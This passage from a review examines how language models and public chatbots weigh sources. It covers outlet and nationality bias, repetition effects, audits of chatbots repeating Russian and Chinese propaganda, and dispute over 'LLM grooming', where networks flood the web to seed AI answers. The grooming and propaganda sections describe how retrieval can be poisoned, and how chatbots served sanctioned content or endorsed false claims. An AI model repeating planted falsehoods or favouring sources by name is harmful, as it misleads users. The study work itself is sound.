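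The team told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This moved the models' preferences back towards the government, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original order.

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, did better. The team trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to match the original model's answers. The original saw each table once, while the copy often saw one of them twice, so the copy learned to answer as if the duplicate were not there. A smaller part of the training kept the copy's answers unchanged when nothing was repeated. With an added instruction to consider credibility, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%, when a table from a government agency was set against one with no source. The copy kept 72.5% of the original preference for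 the agency. The training examples involved only newspapers and private people, so the effect carried over to kinds of source that were not in the training.

The test used one small model, which chose between neat tables. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would have worked just as well here, but it would be harder in a real corpus, where copies are often reworded.

Repetition misleads some models more than others. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 more recent models on 500 invented scenarios that stated where each report came from. Repeating a report changed the choices of Qwen3.5 27B by 2.0 points, and having a second person pass on the same report changed them by 5.7. When the second person had separate evidence instead, the choices moved by a further 58.7 points, so this model largely distinguished repeated reports from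 independent evidence. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) also found that the effects of repetition varied between models in simulated social media feeds. Qwen2.5 7B rated repeated statements higher on every attribute, not only truth.

### Real names in the news

When a model judges real outlets, it can draw on what it learned about them in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from six developers, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Phi-4 and several small open models. They wrote pairs of news stories with the same content, put a different outlet's name on each, and asked the models which story met higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with one another, while the smallest models had weak preferences.

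Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same story. For each event, the model had to choose one of three articles. They ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown, and swapped between the articles.

Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models selected. In most of the larger models, it strengthened an existing tendency to pass over the right-leaning article. The models did select that article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so the low selection rate of right-leaning articles was largely due to the outlet names.

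Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar pattern in citations. They gave five models 1,340 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article on the same event, and counted which articles the answers cited:

citation score = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100

A score of 10 means 55 citations of left-leaning articles for every 45 of right-leaning ones. The models scored between 5.0 (Qwen2.5 7B) and 10.6 (Qwen2.5 14B), with GPT-4o at 9.2. Retrievers that ranked the same articles scored between −2.8 and 1.6, so the slant arose mainly when the model wrote its answer.

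Removing the outlets' names lowered the score considerably, and swapping them lowered it by about as much again. The models also recognised an outlet's politics much more easily than an article's. GPT-4o classified 99.8% of cases correctly from the name alone, but only 63.6% from the text alone.

The slant is consistent but modest, and it's not clear how much of it is an error. Dai and colleagues treat an equal split as neutral, which is fair only if the articles are equally good. Human evaluators judged the articles equally relevant in 94% of a sample of 50 pairs, but equally relevant articles may not be equally accurate. The experiment shows that names influence which article the models choose, but not whether they chose the worse one.

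### Agents that do their own searching

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied the question in live web searches, where each site offers different items. They gave 12 agents 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and academic papers. The agents ran on models from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. This let the researchers compare results that met the same requirements. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

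All 12 agents favoured some sites and avoided others in each of the three fields, and their preferences were largely the same. Ten preferred Booking.com, for instance, and half avoided Expedia.

Site preference often outweighed the request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent selected only one. The median rate of choosing the worse result was 68% when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site, 19% when both sites were neutral, and 2% when the better result came from the preferred site and the worse one from the avoided site.

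Part of this contrast may come from the items rather than the names. The researchers identified the preferred sites from the same searches, so a site with more detailed or better written listings could have been labelled as preferred, and then chosen again, because of those listings. To check, they swapped the sources of two equally suitable results and left the text unchanged. Each model chose the same product more often under the preferred name, by 19 to 65 points. The effect was smaller for academic papers, at 9 to 21 points, and for accommodation, at 3 to 24 points. Names therefore affect the choice independently of the text, but they don't explain the whole preference.

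The team also showed how training can produce such a preference. They trained three models of eight or nine billion parameters on pairs of products labelled with the names of made-up shops, always rewarding the choice that better met the request, regardless of the shop. If one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally suitable. They had learned to use its name as a shortcut for judging quality. If the shop had the better product in only half the pairs, the models showed no preference.

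The same method reduced an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54% to 63% of equal contests, and balanced training lowered this to between 50% and 52%. Khan and colleagues likewise found quite different preferences in two models that different developers had trained further from the same Llama base. They also counted how often each outlet appears near the words "journalistic standards" in collections of training text, but those counts did not explain the models' rankings.

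### Nationality and authorship

Labels can also influence how a model judges an opinion. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from Mistral) write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, in which the statement was attributed to no one, to a language model, or to a person, sometimes of a stated nationality, for a total of 192,000 assessments.

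Without an author, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of the model that wrote the statements and the model that rated them. When the author was "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, which a Chinese company developed, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On international politics its agreement fell by 24.4 points and Grok 2's by 14.2, compared with 2.6 for o3-mini. (Mistral's drop of 4.5 was not statistically significant.)

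DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with an argument that Taiwan was a sovereign state was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. An author's nationality may make an opinion surprising, but it has no bearing on whether the argument for it is sound. The effect varied by topic, and on the war in Gaza the same model agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author.

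Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested labels that identify a text's author as a person or an AI, which are becoming more common on the web. They used questions for which only one retrieved document contained the answer. Some documents were human-written originals and others were versions reworded by Llama 3, and the labels were sometimes false.

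Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 were all more likely to cite a document if it was labelled as human-written, whether or not a person had written it. When the answer was in a human-written document and the labels were correct, 59.9% of Llama 3's citations pointed to that document. Reversing the labels lowered this to 44.8%, and lowered GPT-4's figure from 66.1% to 60.3%. The labels mainly changed which documents were cited, as Llama 3's answers were almost as accurate with the false labels (76.2% correct, compared with 79.0%).

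### Preferences stated and preferences acted on

The preferences a model states when asked do not always match its behaviour. In 2024, Wan and colleagues found little relation between how convincing a model rated a passage and how often it sided with that passage over a conflicting one. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour in 195 combinations of model and source type. In 139 of them, the model favoured the same source in both cases, but more strongly when asked directly. In 38, it favoured one source when asked and the other when it had to choose between conflicting tables. Khan and colleagues found similar reversals. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers on X, but when it judged news stories, it gave more weight to outlets with more followers.

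A model may assess a source correctly without this affecting its answer. In the scenarios by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, two observers gave conflicting reports. Checks had confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports, but only four of the other's eight. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record. Separately, they asked which report it supported, then swapped the two records and asked again. In the last column of the table, 100 means the model always switched to the observer who now had the better record, and 0 means the swap made no difference.

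| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Change in choice after the exchange (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

The scenarios have no official right answer, but the records are informative. If there are only two possibilities, equally likely at the start, and the observers err independently, then the odds in favour of the better observer's report are:

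(7/8 × 4/8) : (1/8 × 4/8) = 7 : 1

That is a probability of 87.5%, so a model that ignores the records discards useful evidence. GPT-5.4 did respond strongly to whether agreeing reports rested on separate evidence. A single test of source use would therefore have missed much of what distinguishes these models.

Models also differ in how they respond when the prompt states how reliable a source is. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong answers from a source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated figure rose from 20% to 90%, the share of wrong answers that Gemma followed rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while Qwen's stayed between 26% and 28%. It can be reasonable to follow a source described as correct 90% of the time, but it is unreasonable to follow a source just as often when it is described as correct only 20% of the time. In *How Much Do You Trust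 A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt said the source was never right.

### Telling a model to ignore the source

General instructions to be fair have mostly failed. Khan and colleagues repeated the AllSides test with an instruction not to be biased towards any particular news source. The instruction did little to reduce the preference and sometimes made models select left-leaning and centrist outlets more often. Dai and colleagues asked for answers and citations that were "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes", and the slant increased in nearly all cases. Having the model first analyse each document for political bias did not help either.

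Instructions that named something to look for worked better. In another test by Khan and colleagues, models chose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. It picked the fastest seller 53.9% of the time without guidance and 69.3% when told to focus on delivery. These sellers were not famous brands, so the instruction had no strong preference to overcome. It may also be easier to add a criterion than to suppress one.

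Song and colleagues tested whether instructions could weaken agents' established preference for a shop. When a listing gave no price, their agents sometimes assumed that the favoured shop would be cheap. Telling five models that the shop had "no relation whatsoever" to the price changed their choices by less than 1.5 points. Telling them that the other shop usually sold cheap products reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false. Adding the missing price, which was the same for both listings, reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points.

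A rule for weighing evidence can help as well. Zhang, Jiang and Lu restated the facts about each observer and added a general principle for how to use them. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, the effect of exchanging the records rose from 1.0 to 64.4 points in one and from 4.6 to 65.0 in the other. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model still did not use the records.

Precise instructions may also make models discount valid evidence, though. Pradhan and Goley gave their models a checklist naming the kinds of statistical error to look for. They measured influence on a scale from 0, where the model followed the other sources, to 1, where it fully adopted the dissenter's estimate. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28, but the influence of valid ones also fell, from 0.68 to 0.50. They describe the overall result as blanket scepticism.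 Their figures for GPT-5.4 look better, with a drop of 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones.

### A fault or a useful guide?

Someone who cannot check a claim has good reason to consider who made it. The models that read two tables about a fictional person could not check either one, so favouring the government's table was a sensible guess. Schuster and colleagues still do not recommend their hierarchy as a rule to follow, because lobbyists can capture institutions, and members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account.

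Models also favour some sources more on subjects that suit them, using the source's name as evidence of expertise. When Khan and colleagues asked for seminar readings, models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health and medicine, but 19% if it was computer vision. Models chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% of those for groceries.

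Other preferences in the same study changed with how an outlet was described, which makes no sense as a judgement of quality. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Models also weighed an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding year. Impostors could exploit the sensitivity to names by choosing ones that resemble those of trusted outlets.

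The most direct test of whether models favour reliable sources is *Learn2Discern*, a benchmark that Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a real news site gave a particular figure and measured how far the model's answer moved. Each of the 132 sites had a reliability score that combined several published ratings.

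The models moved their answers further towards the more reliable site's figure about as often as expected by chance. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, although both effects were weak. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards correct figures but no better at favouring reliable sites. In a survey of 299 American users, most agreed that a model should give more weight to reliable sources and said they would trust it less if it did not. Several simple instructions, such as asking a model to rate the site's reliability before answering, improved parts of its performance.

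The questions may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. One asked what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973, and a news site's general rating is only weak evidence of whether it has such a figure right. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that *Learn2Discern* itself acknowledges this limit, which arises because a source's credibility depends on the claim.

Hiding source names from models would prevent good uses of them as well as bad ones. Dai and colleagues reject this remedy because models would lose a way to tell established journalism from unverified pages. It is better to judge each use by whether the name adds relevant information that the text doesn't provide. It does when two documents disagree about a fact that the model cannot check. It adds much less when hotel listings already show which hotel meets the request, and nothing when the task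 is to assess an argument.

The preferences in these experiments would help with only part of the Relomine question. If the regulator and the local newspaper disagree about how well the drug works, a model that favours government agencies will probably side with the regulator, which is correct. But the company-funded article carries a medical journal's name, and a preference for such journals would give it more influence despite what it leaves out.

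## What sources do public AI assistants rely on in practice?

In laboratory tests of source preference, researchers choose the documents and record what a model does with them. But ChatGPT, Gemini and other public assistants search the live web, and their makers disclose little about how the assistants pick pages. Outside researchers therefore run *audits*, in which they put the same questions to several products and score the answers and links they get back. An audit shows what a user would have received at the time, but it can rarely show which pages the system read and discarded.

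### Two tests of propaganda

In mid-July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The team wrote two questions in English about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the team asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected the premise.

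An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. NPR also compared them with Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian engine Yandex, this time counting only complete failures to challenge the story. A search engine failed when every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though this rule favoured the search engines, because one sound link was enough to pass whether or not anyone would open it.

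The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they appeared for. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

For *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report also published in July by the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights organisation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary Wagner Group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. The researchers questioned models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral in English, French and German.

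Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that in 16.6% of responses the model endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the reader about the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, gives the total as 3,000 responses, so about 500 fell into the first group. In one of these, GPT-4.1 Mini cited an article by the foundation as evidence that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian troops and shops.

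### How both results can be true

In both tests, most answers rejected the propaganda. Part of the remaining difference in results comes from the products. NPR's team tested the chatbots that the public uses, whereas OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the Demos team had used a retired model available only to developers. Mistral also distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant. NPR's figures therefore better reflect what an ordinary user would have seen that summer.

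The claims also differed in how much reliable writing existed about them. All 15 stories in the NPR test had spread widely enough to attract attention, and NewsGuard had fact-checked them. A lurid claim from one obscure website may have no published rebuttal. Researchers use the term *data void* for a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his work AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

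The Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream outlets did not cover (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, October 2026). Claude repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

These figures look worse beside NPR's than they should because "repeated" includes answers that named the source and cast doubt on it. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. That is a reasonable answer when no better source exists. Answers that presented a claim as true are more worrying. They made up 28% of Claude's repetitions and 48% of Mistral's. Out of all 128 answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

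Mistral's answers to the Volnoye question also varied across eight attempts, from reporting no evidence of a Russian capture to presenting the capture as settled fact. An audit with only one attempt per question could have recorded either answer.

The sources that assistants cited also varied with the topic and wording of questions within a single audit. In *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on the war in Ukraine. The Insider reported that 28.5% of responses about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO cited Russian sources, compared with 10% or fewer on war crimes and refugees. ChatGPT cited such sources almost three times as often for manipulatively worded questions as for neutral ones.

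The language of a question may also affect which sources an assistant uses. When NPR asked in English how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked a similar question in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support the claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Both the chatbot and the language differed, so this comparison can't show which one explains the different answers. But a January 2026 study by the Policy Genome project, reported by Euronews (2026), found that the language of a question about the war in Ukraine affected how likely the answer was to contain disinformation.

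Some users ask for a particular source. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. Three of them supplied full summaries with links and quotations, according to Poukhli's *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The Insider ran the headline *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). The requests tested whether assistants provide a way around the sanctions, not which sources they choose on their own.

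### What counts as a failure

How often chatbots refuse to answer can change an audit's results, even if the answers they give are equally accurate. In NewsGuard's August 2024 audit, chatbots declined 31% of questions on controversial news topics and spread false claims in response to 18%. A year later, they declined none and spread false claims in response to 35%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The rate of false claims across all questions almost doubled, but the rate among answered questions rose less, from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%.

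In another NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. They attributed the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots declining to answer, which leaves a falsehood uncorrected but does not repeat it.

Scores that combine several criteria are even harder to interpret. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. So more than half of the election answers failed without containing a factual error, and those failures depend on Forum AI's standards for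 bias and good sourcing.

### What assistants cite on ordinary questions

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of queries than those about Russian propaganda, which most people don't ask. It compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Copilot with the first page of ordinary results from Google and Bing, using 55,936 queries run in the United States. The queries came from search terms that were trending in July and August 2025, related questions and a set of controversial questions.

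The AI engines cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, compared with 10.3 links for ordinary search. Of all the websites that appeared, 37% came up only in AI answers and 38% in both AI answers and ordinary search. Most of the AI engines tended to cite less popular sites. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues scored the sites with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets on factual reporting and political leaning. They concluded that the AI engines did no better than ordinary search on credibility. A few sites strongly affected this comparison. Wikipedia, which scored −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10, made up almost a third of all rated citations, and Gemini, which relied on it most, came last. Bing came first largely because 28% of its rated results were pages on bing.com, which has a high score. The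 averages are therefore a poor measure of how carefully an engine chooses between two news reports.

On politics, the sites leaned left on average for every engine, including ordinary Google and Bing, so a left-leaning average in a chatbot's citations doesn't prove that the language model introduced the lean.

News requests produced a more varied pattern. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs. They repeated this daily for a week in May 2025, collecting 504 answers. Compared with Google News, GPT-4o mini favoured right-leaning and more factual outlets, Claude leaned slightly right and favoured institutions and civil-society groups, and Gemini leaned modestly left. The assistants each returned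 between 117 and 157 different websites, compared with 291 for Google News.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, a July 2025 study, likewise found that news citations were concentrated on a few outlets. The citations leaned liberal, but few were to low-credibility sources. Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that AI engines spread their citations slightly more evenly than ordinary search did, but they counted websites of every kind. The two results are compatible, because an assistant can cite a wide range of websites while getting most of its news from a few outlets.

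An assistant's sources also depend on which outlets it can access. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on 2,100 questions. Researchers wrote the questions from same-day stories in six regional BBC News services between 9 and 22 February 2026, so every question had a relevant BBC page. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9% and Gemini 3 Pro in 4.1%, while GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited it in 0.2% or less. The researchers attribute this largely to the BBC's restrictions on automated copying, which some companies follow more strictly than others.

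The best systems still chose the right multiple-choice answer more than 90% of the time, partly because other sites carry much of the same news. Answers were less accurate when the substitute sources were poorer. Average accuracy was 79.3% for questions from the Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five. On Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. For example, the BBC's Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a chatbot found an English industry site with a figure of 10–12% and answered 10%. A citation to a respectable page would not have alerted the reader that the answer came from a source whose figure differed from the BBC's.

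The Stanford team also changed one detail in some of the American and Canadian questions to make the premise false. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19%, while Grok's held up best, at 70%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so it sometimes spotted the error and still answered wrongly. Chatbots did much better on NPR's loaded questions, perhaps partly because those drew on well-known propaganda stories, while the Stanford questions contained small factual errors.

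### Do propaganda sites seed AI answers or fill gaps?

In March 2025 NewsGuard published a report on the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes Russian propaganda in many languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard concluded that the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than human readers, and the American Sunlight Project counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in one year. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

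The idea behind *LLM grooming* is that someone can get a claim into an assistant's answers by publishing enough copies of it. The copies might end up in the model's training data, or the assistant might find them when it searches the web.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the figure and the explanation. They criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions, using obscure ones, and counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it as fact. On 22 April 2025 they ran each of 13 prompts eight times on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, including four that used it to support disinformation.

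The citations depended heavily on the kind of prompt:

| Prompts | Responses | Responses citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 (0%) |
| 5 adapted from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 on very specific claims in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations to Pravda sites for every kind of prompt. They took the pattern to suggest that chatbots instead cited these sites when they found nothing better. The study is small, and because its 416 responses are repeated answers to only 13 prompts, a different choice of claims could easily have changed the 5% figure.

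The table is also weaker evidence against grooming than the researchers suggest, at least where assistants search the web. A large batch of articles is most likely to dominate the results on a subject nobody else covers, so deliberate seeding and innocent gap-filling would produce much the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, or even create them, but they doubt that Pravda does, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

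Separating intent from effect resolves much of the dispute. Later evidence makes an intent to influence chatbots more plausible. *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites*, a June 2026 entry in the OECD's incident database, describes a campaign in which the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency created thousands of fake websites and copies of Wikipedia to influence search engines and chatbots. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is only a pointer to the underlying reporting. Companies also sell *generative engine optimisation*, the practice of making pages more likely to appear in AI answers, and Demos warns that states could use the same methods. But attempts to influence chatbots may achieve little, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that the people running Kremlin campaigns tend to exaggerate their success.

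The two camps agree about the effect more than their papers' titles suggest. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the Pravda report, argued in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that propaganda exploits gaps in online information. Both accounts imply that reliable reporting on neglected subjects would help. If the seeding is deliberate, however, propagandists can keep moving to new gaps, so developers would also need to exclude their sites.

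Excluding sites from an assistant's searches may not stop it from agreeing with false claims. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to leave out. Among 34 matched answers, the number whose search results included a listed site fell from 30 to one, but about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before (10 and 13, a difference too small to interpret). Other sites may have carried the same claims, as when ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reprinted.

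### When is a lean in citations a bias?

The largest figure for propaganda citations comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. In October and November 2025, it asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, each ending with a request for sources. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of the responses. FDD's own experts decided which outlets belonged in that category, and they included Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government mainly funds, but left out the BBC because they considered it editorially independent. Al Jazeera alone appeared 52% of the time, so classifying it differently would change the total substantially.

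A citation does not show that an answer adopted the source's view. In NPR's test, AI tools cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, but the chatbots mostly debunked the stories. FDD observed that the answers were often more balanced than the articles they cited. It still saw a danger in the links, because a reader who clicks one to check a moderate answer may land on a more extreme article.

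Even if an assistant clearly cites one political side more often, the cause may be which articles it can read. Suppose 40 equally reliable articles cover a strike, 20 in left-leaning outlets and 20 in right-leaning ones. If the outlets block AI systems from reading five of the left-leaning articles and 15 of the right-leaning ones, the assistant can read 15 from the left and five from the right. If it chose among those at random, it would cite left-leaning outlets 75% of the time. An assistant that could read all 40 articles but favored left-leaning outlets could cite them just as often.

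FDD offers availability as an explanation for its results. Al Jazeera publishes a great deal for free, whereas many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI systems. FDD cites a study by the firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages to answer questions. But availability does not explain everything. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, while the first 100 results of a Google search contained no Pravda page. Some of those 100 sites may have been closed to Claude, but probably not all, which suggests that its search tool or the model selected sources poorly.

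Comparing an assistant with Google News, as Minici and colleagues did, controls for some of the unevenness in what outlets publish. It can't fully control for access, because a publisher can allow Google's search crawler but block an AI company's. A stricter audit would record every page the assistant could have read and compare its choices with that pool. The experiment by Dai and colleagues comes close to this by using matched articles, so its result is better evidence of a preference in the model than any count of citations from a public product.

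A slant in the available sources affects the reader in the same way as a slant in the model. If the company behind Relomine pays to make its favourable article free while the independent studies stay behind a paywall, the answer will favour the drug even if the assistant chooses fairly among the sources it can read. The two kinds of slant need different remedies, because retraining the model would not give it access to paywalled studies, and a licensing deal with publishers would not remove a learned preference.

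Citations also don't show everything an assistant used. During the GDI test, Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to work out its sources by reading its answers. A paper from Washington University in St. Louis, mentioned by NPR, found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

Users may put little pressure on companies to choose better sources. In a survey by Ashkinaze and colleagues, most respondents said that a model should give reliable sources more weight. Yet *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* found that neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited news sources significantly affected users' satisfaction with the answers. Zhang, Ye and colleagues point to evidence from Search Arena, where people compare AI search answers, that the number and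 type of citations strongly influence users even when the citations are wrong. A company that tuned its assistant to such ratings would have a reason to add links but little reason to check the sources they link to.

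## Can a system warn that a source is biased?

Few readers check every link in an answer, so a warning beside the answer could help them. "This source is biased" can mean several things, however, and a system needs different information for each:

| Warning | What the system must compare |
|---|---|
| The documents disagree | Each claim with every fetched document |
| This passage is slanted | The wording with the facts, or with another account of them |
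| The source has an interest, or a journal has retracted the paper | The document with funding statements and retraction records |
| All the documents leave something out | The documents with evidence from outside the corpus |

Further down the table, the system needs more information from beyond the passage itself, which generally makes the warning harder to produce.

### When documents disagree

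A system can detect disagreement from the fetched documents alone, but models don't do this reliably while answering. They rarely decline to answer when documents conflict, and *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which leading models identified conflicting information somewhat over 50% of the time.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a separate check for finished answers. A language model first splits the answer into claims, each a single factual statement. It then compares every claim with every document, one at a time, and decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is "conflicted" if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores summarise the result, and lower is better for both:

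CS-C = conflicted claims / all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of: contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Suppose a system has fetched all three documents on Relomine and answers, "Relomine cuts migraines in half, and most patients tolerate it well." The newspaper supports the first claim, but the journal article and the regulator's assessment contradict it. The article and the assessment support the second claim, and the newspaper doesn't mention it. The documents conflict on one of the two claims, so CS-C is 0.5. CS-R is the average of 2/3 for the first claim and 0 for the second, or 0.33.

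A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so acknowledging the conflict in an answer can lower the answer's score. For example, all three documents support at least part of the claim "A newspaper reported that Relomine cuts migraines in half, but the trial found a reduction of 1.5 days a month." If the software treats that sentence as one claim, it does not count the claim as conflicted. The scores therefore measure disagreement that is left out of the answer.

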